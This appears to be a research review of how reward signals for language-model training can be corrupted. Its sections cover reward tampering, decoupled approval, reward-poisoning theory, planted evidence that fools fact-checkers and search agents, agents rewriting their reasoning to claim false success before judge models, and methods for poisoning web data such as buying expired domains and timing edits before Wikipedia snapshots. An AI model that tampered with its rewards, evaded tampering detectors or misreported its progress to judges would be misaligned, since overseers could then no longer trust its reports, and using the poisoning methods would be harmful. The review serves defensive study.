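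- With ordinary feedback, the learner sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), since either observation might be false.
- With decoupled feedback, the learner sees both rewards from each state, and both times it sees (0, 1). Any other answer would require both states to be corrupt, so (0, 1) must be true.

If at most q states are corrupt, a learner can recover a state's true reward by majority vote, provided it can observe that reward from more than 2q states. It can also recover the reward from a single observation made in a state known to be safe. For a verifier, this would mean that five sources are enough if an attacker can corrupt at most two of them.

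On the open web, q is hard to know. The theorem assumes a fixed set of observers, but an attacker can publish new pages, and other sites may copy a false claim without checking it. Five pages that all took the date from the same vandalised encyclopedia entry count as only one observer. A reference answer that a person has checked against the original treaty is closer to a safe state, but developers use web search where they lack such answers.

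### Changing the scoring program or its evidence

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) ask when a learner would benefit from corrupting its own reward. They distinguish reward tampering, in which the learner changes the process that produces the reward, from reward gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in that process without changing it.

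Their running example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. It should earn a point for each diamond in a goal area and lose a point for each rock. In one version, the agent can walk onto a tile that switches the value of a rock from −1 to +1. The best strategy for earning reward is to step on that tile and fill the goal area with rocks and diamonds. This is reward function tampering, and its equivalent in language model training is editing the scoring script.

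In another version, the scoring rule is fixed, but it relies on a camera view that the agent can alter. The agent collects fake diamonds, which behave like little pictures taped over the lens, and walks to the goal area. The scoring rule works perfectly and counts diamonds that do not exist. Everitt and Hutter call this input tampering. A policy that edited a web page before its verifier read the page would be doing the same thing. (They also describe feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the data that trains the reward function.)

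The two problems need different solutions. The proposed solution to function tampering is for the agent to evaluate its plans with its current reward function. An agent whose current reward function penalizes rocks will predict that flipping the switch leads to a goal area full of rocks, and will give that plan a low score. This doesn't prevent tampering with the camera, because the current reward function would still count the fake diamonds.

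The proposed solution to input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera view. An agent that taped pictures of diamonds over its own lens knows there are no diamonds behind them.

Both ideas are hard to apply to language models. The first requires evaluating plans before acting on them, whereas GRPO only reinforces what has already earned reward. The second requires a way to read the policy's beliefs, and Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that people may be unable to interpret an agent's internal representation. The second idea would also fail against an outsider who plants false information. If a planted page had convinced the policy that the parties signed the treaty on 28 July, a reward based on its beliefs would reinforce the error.

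### Rewarding an action that the policy did not take

Most simulated environments cannot be used to study tampering, because the agent has no way to interfere with the channel that delivers its reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a three-dimensional world at DeepMind, without such a protected channel. The reward is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push or throw them. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading too. The researchers keep the true reward separately and use it only for evaluation.

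In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, the same group (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this world to test a training method they call decoupled approval. At each step, the policy chooses two actions independently and carries out the first. A supervisor scores the second, called the query, and training uses only that score. The score reflects how good the action would be in the long run, so the policy does not have to add up later rewards.

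A small example shows why this helps. Suppose that working deserves a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but that tampering adds 10 to whatever score the system records next. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the policy learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the recorded scores are:

| Action taken | Score if the query is "work" | Score if the query is "tamper" |
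|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

Whichever action the policy takes, working scores one point more than tampering. The extra 10 points go to both queries equally, so they don't change this difference. Uesato and colleagues prove that if the corruption adds the same amount for every query, the expected update is the same as it would be without corruption. The proof requires the action and the query to be chosen independently. The bonus c depends on the action taken, and the direction of the update, ∇log π(k), depends only on the query k. The average of their product is therefore the product of their averages, which is zero because ∇log π(k) always averages to zero.

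They tested the method on a task in which the agent collects apples and can unlock a door to reach a large apple. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent tampered with the blocks and the true reward it earned.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
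| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably hit the blocks by accident. Most of the improvement came from using approval scores, not from decoupling them, since an agent that plans only one step ahead has no reason to seek out the blocks. In a Q-learning version of the method, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

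The detector caught every episode that involved tampering when the agent had trained without it. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof does not cover poisoned sources, because a false encyclopedia page affects answers unequally. It raises the score of one answer, 28 July, and lowers the score of the true one. If the supervisor relied on that page, the query "28 July" would earn the reward whatever the policy had just done. Uesato and colleagues recognise the general problem, which they call self-aggrandizing actions, and think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They also needed accurate approval scores, which they took from a network trained on the true rewards. A developer who had such a scorer for factual questions would not need web search to check the answers.

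The underlying idea is still useful when the policy itself does the tampering. Reflection AI's separation of the verifier from the policy's environment is a simple application of it.

### When an attacker can afford to poison rewards

The discussion so far has not considered how much an attacker must corrupt the rewards for an attack to succeed. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines this, and whether some learning problems are impossible to attack with only a small amount of corruption.

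In this setting, the attacker sees every action and can change every reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to follow a particular target policy in almost every episode, while the total size of its changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average change per episode then shrinks towards zero.

This is possible because the attacker changes only the rewards for actions other than the target ones, making those other actions look worse. As the learner comes to prefer the target actions, it tries the others less often, so the attacker has fewer and fewer rewards to change.

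The strategy fails if the attacker cannot make the other actions look worse without affecting the target. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear decision processes, in which every reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and the transitions between states are linear in the same features. Suppose the only feature is answer length, and the attacker wants answers of medium length. A positive weight gives the longest answer the highest reward, and a negative weight gives it to the shortest. No weight makes the medium answer best, so the attacker cannot succeed with only a little corruption of the rewards.

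Their theorem turns this into a test, which is to find new reward weights, within a size limit, that keep the target actions' rewards unchanged and make each target action better than every alternative by the largest possible margin, ε\*. A low-cost attack exists if and only if ε\* is above 0. Otherwise, the cost of attacking at least one standard learning algorithm must grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even though that algorithm has no special defences.

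An attacker who does not know the features' effects in advance has to estimate them while the learner trains. Under further conditions, including a particular type of learner, the total cost of a successful attack over T episodes is at most on the order of T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. Training for 16 times as many episodes raises that limit eightfold but halves the limit per episode.

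Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on three simulated control tasks, including one where an attacker tried to make a two-legged robot run backwards. They first learned an approximately linear description of each task. The attacker achieved the goal in 97% to 100% of the cases where the test predicted success, and failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where it predicted failure.

Several of the theorem's assumptions do not hold for a language model that learns from web sources. Someone who edits a web page cannot see the policy's answers or adjust each reward, which makes the attack harder. But a single edit can affect every rollout that relies on the page, and it takes the same effort whether there are eight or 8,000. The theorem also assumes that the learner explores enough to eventually find the best-rewarded actions, whereas a policy trained with GRPO may never produce the planted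 answer.

The theorem's linear features are the hardest part to apply to language models. They protect some problems because changing the reward for one action unavoidably changes the rewards for others. A language model's shared weights might offer similar protection if uncorrupted rewards on related questions moved the policy back towards correct answers. The shared weights might also spread the damage by carrying a false answer from the poisoned question to others that nobody had attacked. The test cannot show which effect would be stronger, because the theorem's features are fixed while a language model's representations change as it trains.

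## Laboratory attacks on fact-checkers and judges that read outside evidence

To steer a policy towards a false date, an attacker must get the verifier to accept that date and reject the true one. Several research groups have tested whether false evidence can mislead automatic fact-checkers, search agents and judge models in this way. They kept the checking system fixed and trained no policy on its verdicts, so their results cover only the second step of the chain, from a changed source to a wrong verdict.

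### Getting retrieved and being believed

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever picks a few texts from a large collection and a language model answers from them. The retriever typically converts the question Q and every text T into lists of numbers called embeddings, then picks the k texts that score highest on

score(Q, T) = similarity(f(Q), g(T))

where f and g are the models that produce the embeddings. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever must pick it (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the language model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). So, roughly,

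P(attack succeeds) = P(retriever picks the text) × P(text changes the answer, given that the retriever picks it)

A planted text must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the false answer, and these two conditions can conflict. For example, a text that just repeats the question scores highly with the retriever but gives the model no reason to produce the false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that argues for the false answer. They planted five such texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million, without access to the retriever or the language model. The model gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions.

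That system looked up each question directly. Many fact-checkers first break a claim into smaller questions, which makes them harder to fool. For example, to check the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial, a fact-checker may search for who first published the letter and find that it came from a satirical website. A planted text stating that the letter is real doesn't answer that question, so the retriever may never pick it.

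*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on these sub-questions. A language model guesses up to ten questions that the fact-checker will ask, chooses consistent false answers, and predicts the search queries. It then writes pieces of false evidence of up to 30 words and puts a likely query before each one. The attacker cannot see the fact-checker's internal workings but can submit the claim beforehand and read the verdict and its stated reasons. The attacker uses those reasons to identify which sub-questions matter most and plants more false evidence for them.

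The group tested two systems that break claims down, DEFAME and InFact, and a simple one that does not. They used real claims that professional fact-checkers had labelled, and kept only those that the system under attack had judged correctly. Each claim came with an average of about 823 genuine pieces of evidence, so a poison rate of 1% means roughly eight planted pieces and 8% means about 66. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each attack reversed.

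| System | PoisonedRAG, 1% | Fact2Fiction, 1% | PoisonedRAG, 8% | Fact2Fiction, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 42.4 | 43.4 | 57.4 | 65.7 |
| DEFAME | 33.5 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 63.6 |
| InFact | 35.8 | 46.0 | 45.3 | 59.9 |

Breaking claims down gave some protection against the older attack and almost none against an attacker who expected it.

He and colleagues also measured how much of the retrieved evidence was planted, which helps to separate the two conditions. On DEFAME at the 1% rate, the share was about 65% for both attacks, so Fact2Fiction's advantage came from more convincing text. A crude attack that restated the false claim, or denied the true one, supplied half of the retrieved evidence but reversed only 17.8% of verdicts. On InFact, Fact2Fiction reversed 46% of verdicts although only a quarter of the retrieved evidence was planted.

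The effect on training, where the verifier would judge the same question many times, is hard to predict from these averages. If InFact always reversed its verdict on the same 46% of claims, a policy would learn those claims backwards and the others correctly. If it instead reversed its verdict on each claim 46% of the time, both error rates would be 0.46 and J would be 0.08, so the policy would still move towards the truth, but very slowly.

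On a further 19% of claims, InFact gave some other wrong verdict, such as "not enough evidence". A reward that requires supporting evidence would fail an answer that received that verdict, but one that penalizes only contradictions, like Chen, Asai and colleagues' binary reward, would let the answer pass.

### When true evidence is still there

A text that persuades a model on its own may fail when the model also reads true evidence. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier attacks for often assuming that planted text would dominate the retrieved passages. They planted only one to five passages per claim.

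In one attack, the attacker has no access to the fact-checker and instead tests false passages on a substitute language model. The attacker searches the web for passages that contradict a false claim, gives them to the model along with a draft passage supporting the claim, and asks whether the claim is true. If the model answers correctly, another model rewrites the draft and the attacker tries again. In a test on 100 claims, 41% needed only one draft and 65% succeeded within five rounds, at an average cost of $0.013 per successful passage.

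The resulting passages often explain away the true evidence. One, an invented news report, said that another actor had performed all of Leonardo DiCaprio's scenes in *The Wolf of Wall Street* and that the studio had digitally added DiCaprio's likeness. A genuine page that lists DiCaprio as the star does little to refute this story.

Wu and colleagues tested 11 language models as fact-checkers on 100 claims from each of four datasets, covering general knowledge, science, climate and health. They report an average attack success rate of 86% with fewer than one planted passage per million in the collection searched. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it appears to come from the setting in which the attacker planted five passages and the fact-checker read five. The retriever found nearly all the planted passages, so the fact-checker saw hardly any true evidence.

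When the fact-checker read ten passages, at most five of them planted, the attack succeeded on 80% of claims with open-source models, 67% with reasoning models and 65% with commercial ones. A single planted passage among the ten reversed GPT-4o's verdict on 48% of the scientific claims and 21% of the health claims. Only full reversals counted as successes, so a verdict of "not enough information" was a failed attack.

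Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, controlled the mixture more tightly by skipping retrieval. They gave each fact-checker three documents about a claim and replaced none, one, two or all three with false ones. This tests only the generation condition, but it ensures that every method receives the same evidence. Their benchmark has 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. The false documents imitate generative engine optimization, the practice of writing web pages so that AI search tools will find and cite them.

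The next table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy, in percent, when the false documents were real ones with key facts changed.

| Checking method | None false | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direct judgment | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| Arguments for and against (RAFTS) | 51.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Fact-by-fact checking (SAFE) | 49.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| Assessment in several stages (STEEL) | 53.9 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 6.3 |

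The accuracy on clean evidence looks low partly because the fact-checkers must choose among six labels, from "true" through "half true" to "false", plus "uncertain", and only an exact match counts. With partial credit for near misses, one false document lowered RAFTS's score from 82.5 to 61.4, a much smaller drop than the table suggests, so many of its new errors were probably shifts to a neighbouring label. If a developer converted these labels into a reward of 0 or 1, only errors that crossed the cutoff would corrupt the reward.

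SAFE is the method most like the claim-by-claim rewards that some developers use in training. When one of the three documents was false, it did worse than a single direct judgment, both with this model and with the other one tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Checking each fact separately doesn't help if the same false document supplies the evidence for the fact that matters.

### Which false texts work best

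The edited real documents did the most damage of the four kinds that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried. When all three documents were false, accuracy averaged 9.2% across methods and models for edited documents, compared with 11.6% and 12.2% for two kinds of invented document. Changing one date in an encyclopedia article is this sort of edit, and it takes much less skill than inventing a persuasive article.

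Documents with instructions for the fact-checker to ignore other evidence were the least effective, at 14.6%. Wu and colleagues also found that planted instructions worked poorly. A comparison attack that used them reversed between 4% and 18% of GPT-4o's verdicts when the model read ten passages.

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe Potemkin, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the results the tools return. An attacker would need to control a tool or its output to do this. In one set of experiments, five agents judged claims after receiving ten passages, a varying number of them false. Excluding cases in which the agent declined to judge, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 7.9% with no false passages to 40.2% with one, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five.

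False passages misled the agents 54.8% of the time when written in the neutral style of a news agency, 42.4% when written as formal academic prose full of citations, and 36.9% when written as gossip.

Apparent agreement between sources adds to the effect. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, invented product brands and planted pages about them in a collection of 72,039 real web pages. They wrote three versions of each false claim: a bare assertion, one set in a plausible guide or review, and one with ratings, certificates and user reports that seemed to confirm it. Ten agents then searched the collection and recommended products.

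In runs where the agent saw the planted material, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended a fake brand 29.7% of the time with the bare assertion, 38.6% with the guide and 51.6% with the apparent confirmation. For GPT-5.6, the figures were 33.3%, 47.6% and 46.8%. Some of the other agents did not get steadily worse, but on average they became less likely to recognize the evidence as unreliable.

When Bi and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that told the agents to be cautious, the agents obtained independent evidence about the fake brand in about 17% of runs, up from 2%. They did so equally often for all three versions, yet still endorsed the brand in 28.6% of runs with the bare assertion and 38.6% with the apparent confirmation. Choosing a fitness tracker is a more open-ended task than checking a date, so these percentages may not carry over to a verifier. The agents' trouble telling independent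 sources from copies is more likely to carry over, and the same problem undermines majority voting among web pages.

In Potemkin's other attack, Zhan and colleagues added fake papers to an academic citation network so that following the references led in a circle. This attack doesn't require the agent to believe anything false. Agents entered these loops in 59% of runs, and those that did spent about half of their steps there. A verifier that ran out of steps might return no verdict. If the training code scored a missing verdict as 0 for every rollout, the policy would learn nothing from the question.

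### Older and newer models

Zhan and colleagues compare model generations most directly, because they ran the same tests on later models from the same developers. The table gives percentages, with the older model first. The rates of wrong verdicts are for tests in which five of the ten passages were false.

| Developer's models | Wrong verdicts | Runs that entered a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 → 26.3 | 25.3 → 58.0 |
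| GPT-4o → GPT-5.2 | 58.0 → 39.1 | 94.6 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B → Qwen3.5-397B | 76.2 → 46.5 | 96.1 → 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.2 → 52.4 | 74.7 → 71.4 |

Every developer's newer model was better at resisting false passages, though even the best was wrong about a quarter of the time. The newer models were not consistently better at avoiding the loops. Across all of them, including Kimi-K2.5, 72.7% of runs entered one, which the group describes as essentially unchanged. The older models averaged 59.1%, but that includes Llama 3, which hardly used its tools and so had little chance to enter a loop. Without Llama 3, the older average is also 72.7%.

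The benefit of reasoning before answering is less clear. Bi and colleagues tested the same models with and without it. With ordinary instructions, reasoning cut Kimi-K3's endorsements of fake brands from 47.8% to 38.1% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 50.3% to 34.2%. Wu and colleagues call reasoning models more vulnerable than other kinds, but their own figures are mixed. When the fact-checker read ten passages, one planted passage fooled the reasoning model o1-mini more often than GPT-4o on three of the four collections, but five planted passages fooled it less often on three of the four. Comparing a model with itself is the fairer test, so reasoning probably helps, but a large share of attacks still succeed.

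### What the attacker has to know

Fact2Fiction and ADMIT both give the attacker the exact claim the fact-checker will judge. In training, the policy writes the claims, so the attacker has to guess them. Guessing is easy for a short factual question, since an answer about the Treaty of Versailles will contain one of a few likely dates. It is much harder for a long answer with dozens of claims, especially if the prompts are private.

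The attack's success seems to depend little on the claim's exact wording. He et al. planted evidence for one version of a claim and had the system check a paraphrase. At the 1% poison rate, the attack's success fell from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. Because the paraphrase kept the claim's meaning, the test doesn't cover an attacker who has guessed the wrong claim.

Some rewards also retrieve evidence differently. Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward searches its cached pages for words shared with the policy's whole response. That kind of word matching still retrieved ADMIT's passages easily, but the attacker knew the claim and could start each passage with likely search queries.

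Fact2Fiction's attacker also reads the fact-checker's reasons, which a public service might publish but a private verifier would not. When He and colleagues spread the planted evidence evenly over the sub-questions instead of using the reasons to set priorities, the attack's success rate on InFact fell from 46.0% to 33.6% at the 1% rate, but only from 59.9% to 56.9% at the 8% rate. Keeping the reasons secret therefore helps mainly against attackers who can plant very little evidence.

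Both attacks made fact-checkers reject true claims and accept false ones, but with evidence written separately for each claim. Neither experiment tested two competing answers against the same planted text. A page that gives 28 July as the treaty's date would probably count both for that date and against 28 June. On less clear-cut subjects, a fact-checker might accept both answers, which would not teach the policy to prefer the false one.

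### Attacks that adapt to the defender

A real attacker and defender could both keep changing tactics. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated this contest over three rounds in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, using search agents that answer questions requiring several facts.

The attacker keeps a pool of up to ten written strategies for forging documents. For each question, it picks a strategy, writes a document and inserts it into the search results. A language model then compares the agent's reasoning in successful and failed attacks and rewrites the strategy. The new version replaces a similar one only if it succeeds more often. One early strategy was to write contradictory histories. A later strategy derived from it used several fake documents that appeared to confirm the same error independently.

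The defender's prompt describes the attacker's strategies. The group tested the agents before and after updating this description to cover the latest strategies. They counted an attack as successful if the agent either adopted the forged evidence or noticed a conflict it could not resolve and refused to answer.

The group mostly adds the two kinds of success together. Counted this way, the evolving attack succeeded 74.6% of the time in the first round, when the agents had no warning, and 64.9% in the third round, when they had a current one. AuthChain, an existing attack that does not evolve, succeeded 55.7% of the time without an updated warning and 37.5% with one. The results look different when the two kinds of success are counted separately. The table averages the published results over five models and three sets of questions.

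| Attack | Adopted forged evidence | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| AuthChain, before the updated warning | 51% | 5% |
| AuthChain, after the updated warning | 24% | 14% |
| Evolving attack, round 1, no warning | 27% | 48% |
| Evolving attack, round 3, after the updated warning | 17% | 48% |

The evolving attack mostly stopped agents from answering. For a verifier, refusing is less harmful than accepting a falsehood, because a refusal gives the policy nothing to learn from. An attacker who wants to teach the policy a particular falsehood needs the verifier to accept it, and the older attack was better at that in both conditions.

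The averages also hide large differences between models. On one set of questions, GLM-5.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 30% in the first round, but a warning restored it to 82%, and it stayed near 80% in later rounds. Qwen3-Max also started at 92% and fell to 20%, and the warning raised it only to 22%. (An answer counted as accurate only if the forged material had not affected the agent's reasoning.)

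This attacker could read the agent's reasoning after each attempt, which helped it a great deal. Someone attacking a private training run would not see the verifier's reasoning, though they might practise on a similar public model.

### When the policy writes the evidence

Judge models also read text the policy writes. For tasks such as booking a hotel online, a judge often sees the agent's actions, screenshots of the pages it visited and its written reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests whether changing the reasoning alone can change the verdict. The experimenters had a language model rewrite the agent's reasoning at each step of 800 recorded attempts at web tasks and left every action and screenshot unchanged.

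In one attempt, an agent asked to find a hot spring package starting on 30 March clicked on 31 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly marked the attempt as a failure. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to say that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed this, the judge marked the attempt as a success.

Inventing progress in this way was the most effective of five strategies, raising the false positive rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for the judges GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. GPT-4o's rate rose from about 29% to about 56%. Making the reasoning sound more confident, without adding false claims, typically raised the rate by 5 to 10 points. The largest increases reported for two other judges were smaller, at 7.5 points for o4-mini and 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, but o4-mini's rate still more than doubled because it started so low.

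Poor reading of screenshots explains only part of the problem. When the experimenters replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, invented claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points.

In a smaller test, two live agents based on the same model attempted 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o's verdicts overstated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 points, and GLM-4.1V's verdicts overstated it by 19.6.

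If GPT-4o's false positive rate rises by 27 points and it recognizes real successes as often as before, J falls by 0.27. If the errors were random, this drop would only slow learning, but a policy can exploit them because it controls what it writes. On a task the policy cannot yet do, a rollout that claims success will earn the reward more often than one that admits failure, and GRPO will reinforce the claim. The experiment trained no policy, so it does not show how readily a model would learn to claim success falsely.

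Even honest expressions of doubt can affect a verdict. Zhan and colleagues gave agents pairs of claims that differed only in how certain they sounded. The agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims that contained phrases such as "results suggest", but only 6.8% of those stated confidently. Rewarding a policy with such a checker would create an incentive to stop expressing doubt. However, the percentages imply only about ten and five errors respectively, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

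Telling the judge to distrust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. But judges that resisted manipulation better also missed more real successes, and *Gaming the Judge* concludes that the warnings mainly made judges stricter. Removing the reasoning altogether eliminates this kind of manipulation, but it lowered the share of real successes that o4-mini recognized by about 13 points. Because o4-mini's false positive rate under manipulation was only about 14%, even preventing every false positive would have left J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) roughly unchanged.

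## How easily outsiders can change web pages, datasets and software packages

Most of the attacks on fact-checkers described so far began with the false evidence already in the material the fact-checker searched. A real attacker has to put that evidence on a page the verifier will read, and it has to stay there until the verifier reads it.

### Comments on pages that searches keep returning

Different queries from a research agent often return the same forum threads, so outsiders may be able to influence what the agent reads even though they cannot predict its many queries. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription and finding Mexican food near Austin. Between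 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from eight sites that publish users' posts, mostly Reddit. On at least ten of the topics, each agent retrieved at least one of these pages for several different questions.

An attacker could therefore add a comment to one of these pages and reach people who word their questions about the topic differently. Zhang and colleagues simulated this without posting anything. Their program intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to a chosen page's snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows with a link. In one test, the program added a recommendation for Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, and Co-STORM's report then recommended it.

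The table shows the results, in percent, when the program altered one page per topic.

| Agent | Runs in which the altered snippet reached the agent | Reports that named the fake product or business | Reports that named it, among runs the snippet reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |

The success rate of 38% to 51% in the paper's abstract matches the last column. Over all runs, the rate was 22% to 37%, and it rose to between 33% and 46% when the program altered three pages per topic. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. These words were typically less than 4% of the text the agents received, but the agents still named the fake in 30% to 53% of the runs that included them.

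The simulated attack was easier in some ways than a real one would be. Zhang and colleagues chose the target pages from the agents' own search records for the same questions, whereas a real attacker would have to guess them from ordinary searches. The planted words also appeared in every snippet for the chosen page, although a real search engine might show another part of the thread. The simulation also had no moderators, who might delete the comment on a real site.

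Real attackers are trying this, however. After an early draft of the paper attracted publicity, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already planting posts to influence AI answers, and they changed their practices in response. Their accounts don't show how often these attempts succeed. When Zhang and colleagues simulated such an attack on 460 questions about supplements, Co-STORM named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

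A verifier checking a treaty's date would probably be harder to mislead, because many web pages would contradict a false date, while none contradicts a recommendation for an invented restaurant. The group also deliberately chose topics that people discuss on forums. The choice of search system seems to matter too. Sites with user posts supplied 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% of those in reports by OpenAI Deep Research. The group did not attack either system, because that would have meant posting false material on the live web. Among the training rewards described earlier, DR Tulu's is probably the most exposed to this attack, because its questions are open-ended and its rubrics draw on search results.

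### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit can still have a permanent effect if somebody copies the page before they undo it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that depend on when a developer collects a page.

The first, split-view poisoning, changes a page after a dataset has listed it. Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and choose what later users download from it. The group calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. They also bought some expired domains and recorded the requests, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than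 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

Replacing very few images is enough to do harm. When the group replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it, the model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of attempts. They checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used this attack and found none.

The same weakness would affect a reward system that stored a link to its evidence and fetched the page during training. If the site's domain registration lapsed in the meantime, anyone who then registered the domain would control the evidence. A system that stored the page's text, as Chen, Asai and colleagues' does, would be safe from this attack.

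The second attack, frontrunning, changes a page just before somebody copies it. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live site and instead publishes complete snapshots. At the time of the study, it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach article i:

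tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the time the current snapshot starts, and the bracketed term is how long the previous snapshot took to reach the article. Most estimates were within about 30 minutes of the time the group later worked out from the edit records. An edit made shortly before the snapshot reaches the article stays in the snapshot even if an editor undoes it soon afterwards.

The attacker has to edit late enough that nobody undoes the change before the snapshot, but early enough that the snapshot includes it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that well-timed edits would get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. About 32% of reversals in those records took more than an hour. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves. Account bans would lower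 these rates in practice, and repeated attempts on the same article would raise them.

A reward system that takes its documents from an official Wikipedia snapshot also has this weakness. A developer's own cache is harder to attack because outsiders don't know when the developer will collect the pages. If a false date stays on a page for one hour, and the developer downloads that page once at a random time in a 30-day month, the chance that the copy contains the false date is 1 in 720.

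An attacker targeting a private cache gains much more from a falsehood that nobody notices than from obvious vandalism. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade. Any cache built in those years could have included them.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a code computed from its contents that no longer matches if the image changes. The researchers also added a check for these hashes to the most popular download tool. But harmless changes such as resizing alter the hash too, so the check also rejects usable images. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three large datasets published after the first version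 of the paper had no hashes.

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release while editors correct it, but they do not report that Wikipedia has adopted either idea.

### Propaganda and subjects that few pages cover

The best-documented attempt to influence AI systems through the web is the Pravda network, about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to the network in chatbot answers and in other sources that a verifier might trust, including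 Wikipedia's references and the notes that X users add to misleading posts.

Researchers disagree about how much the Pravda network misleads chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found a much lower rate. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times, from Britain and Switzerland, and found that 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. They criticized NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as false.

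They argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. None came from prompts about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. Thirteen prompts are too few to establish the cause, but later evidence also suggests this explanation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots, asked 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods in a test with NewsGuard, debunked them about three-quarters of the time. It also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, of the University of Zurich, which found more errors where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

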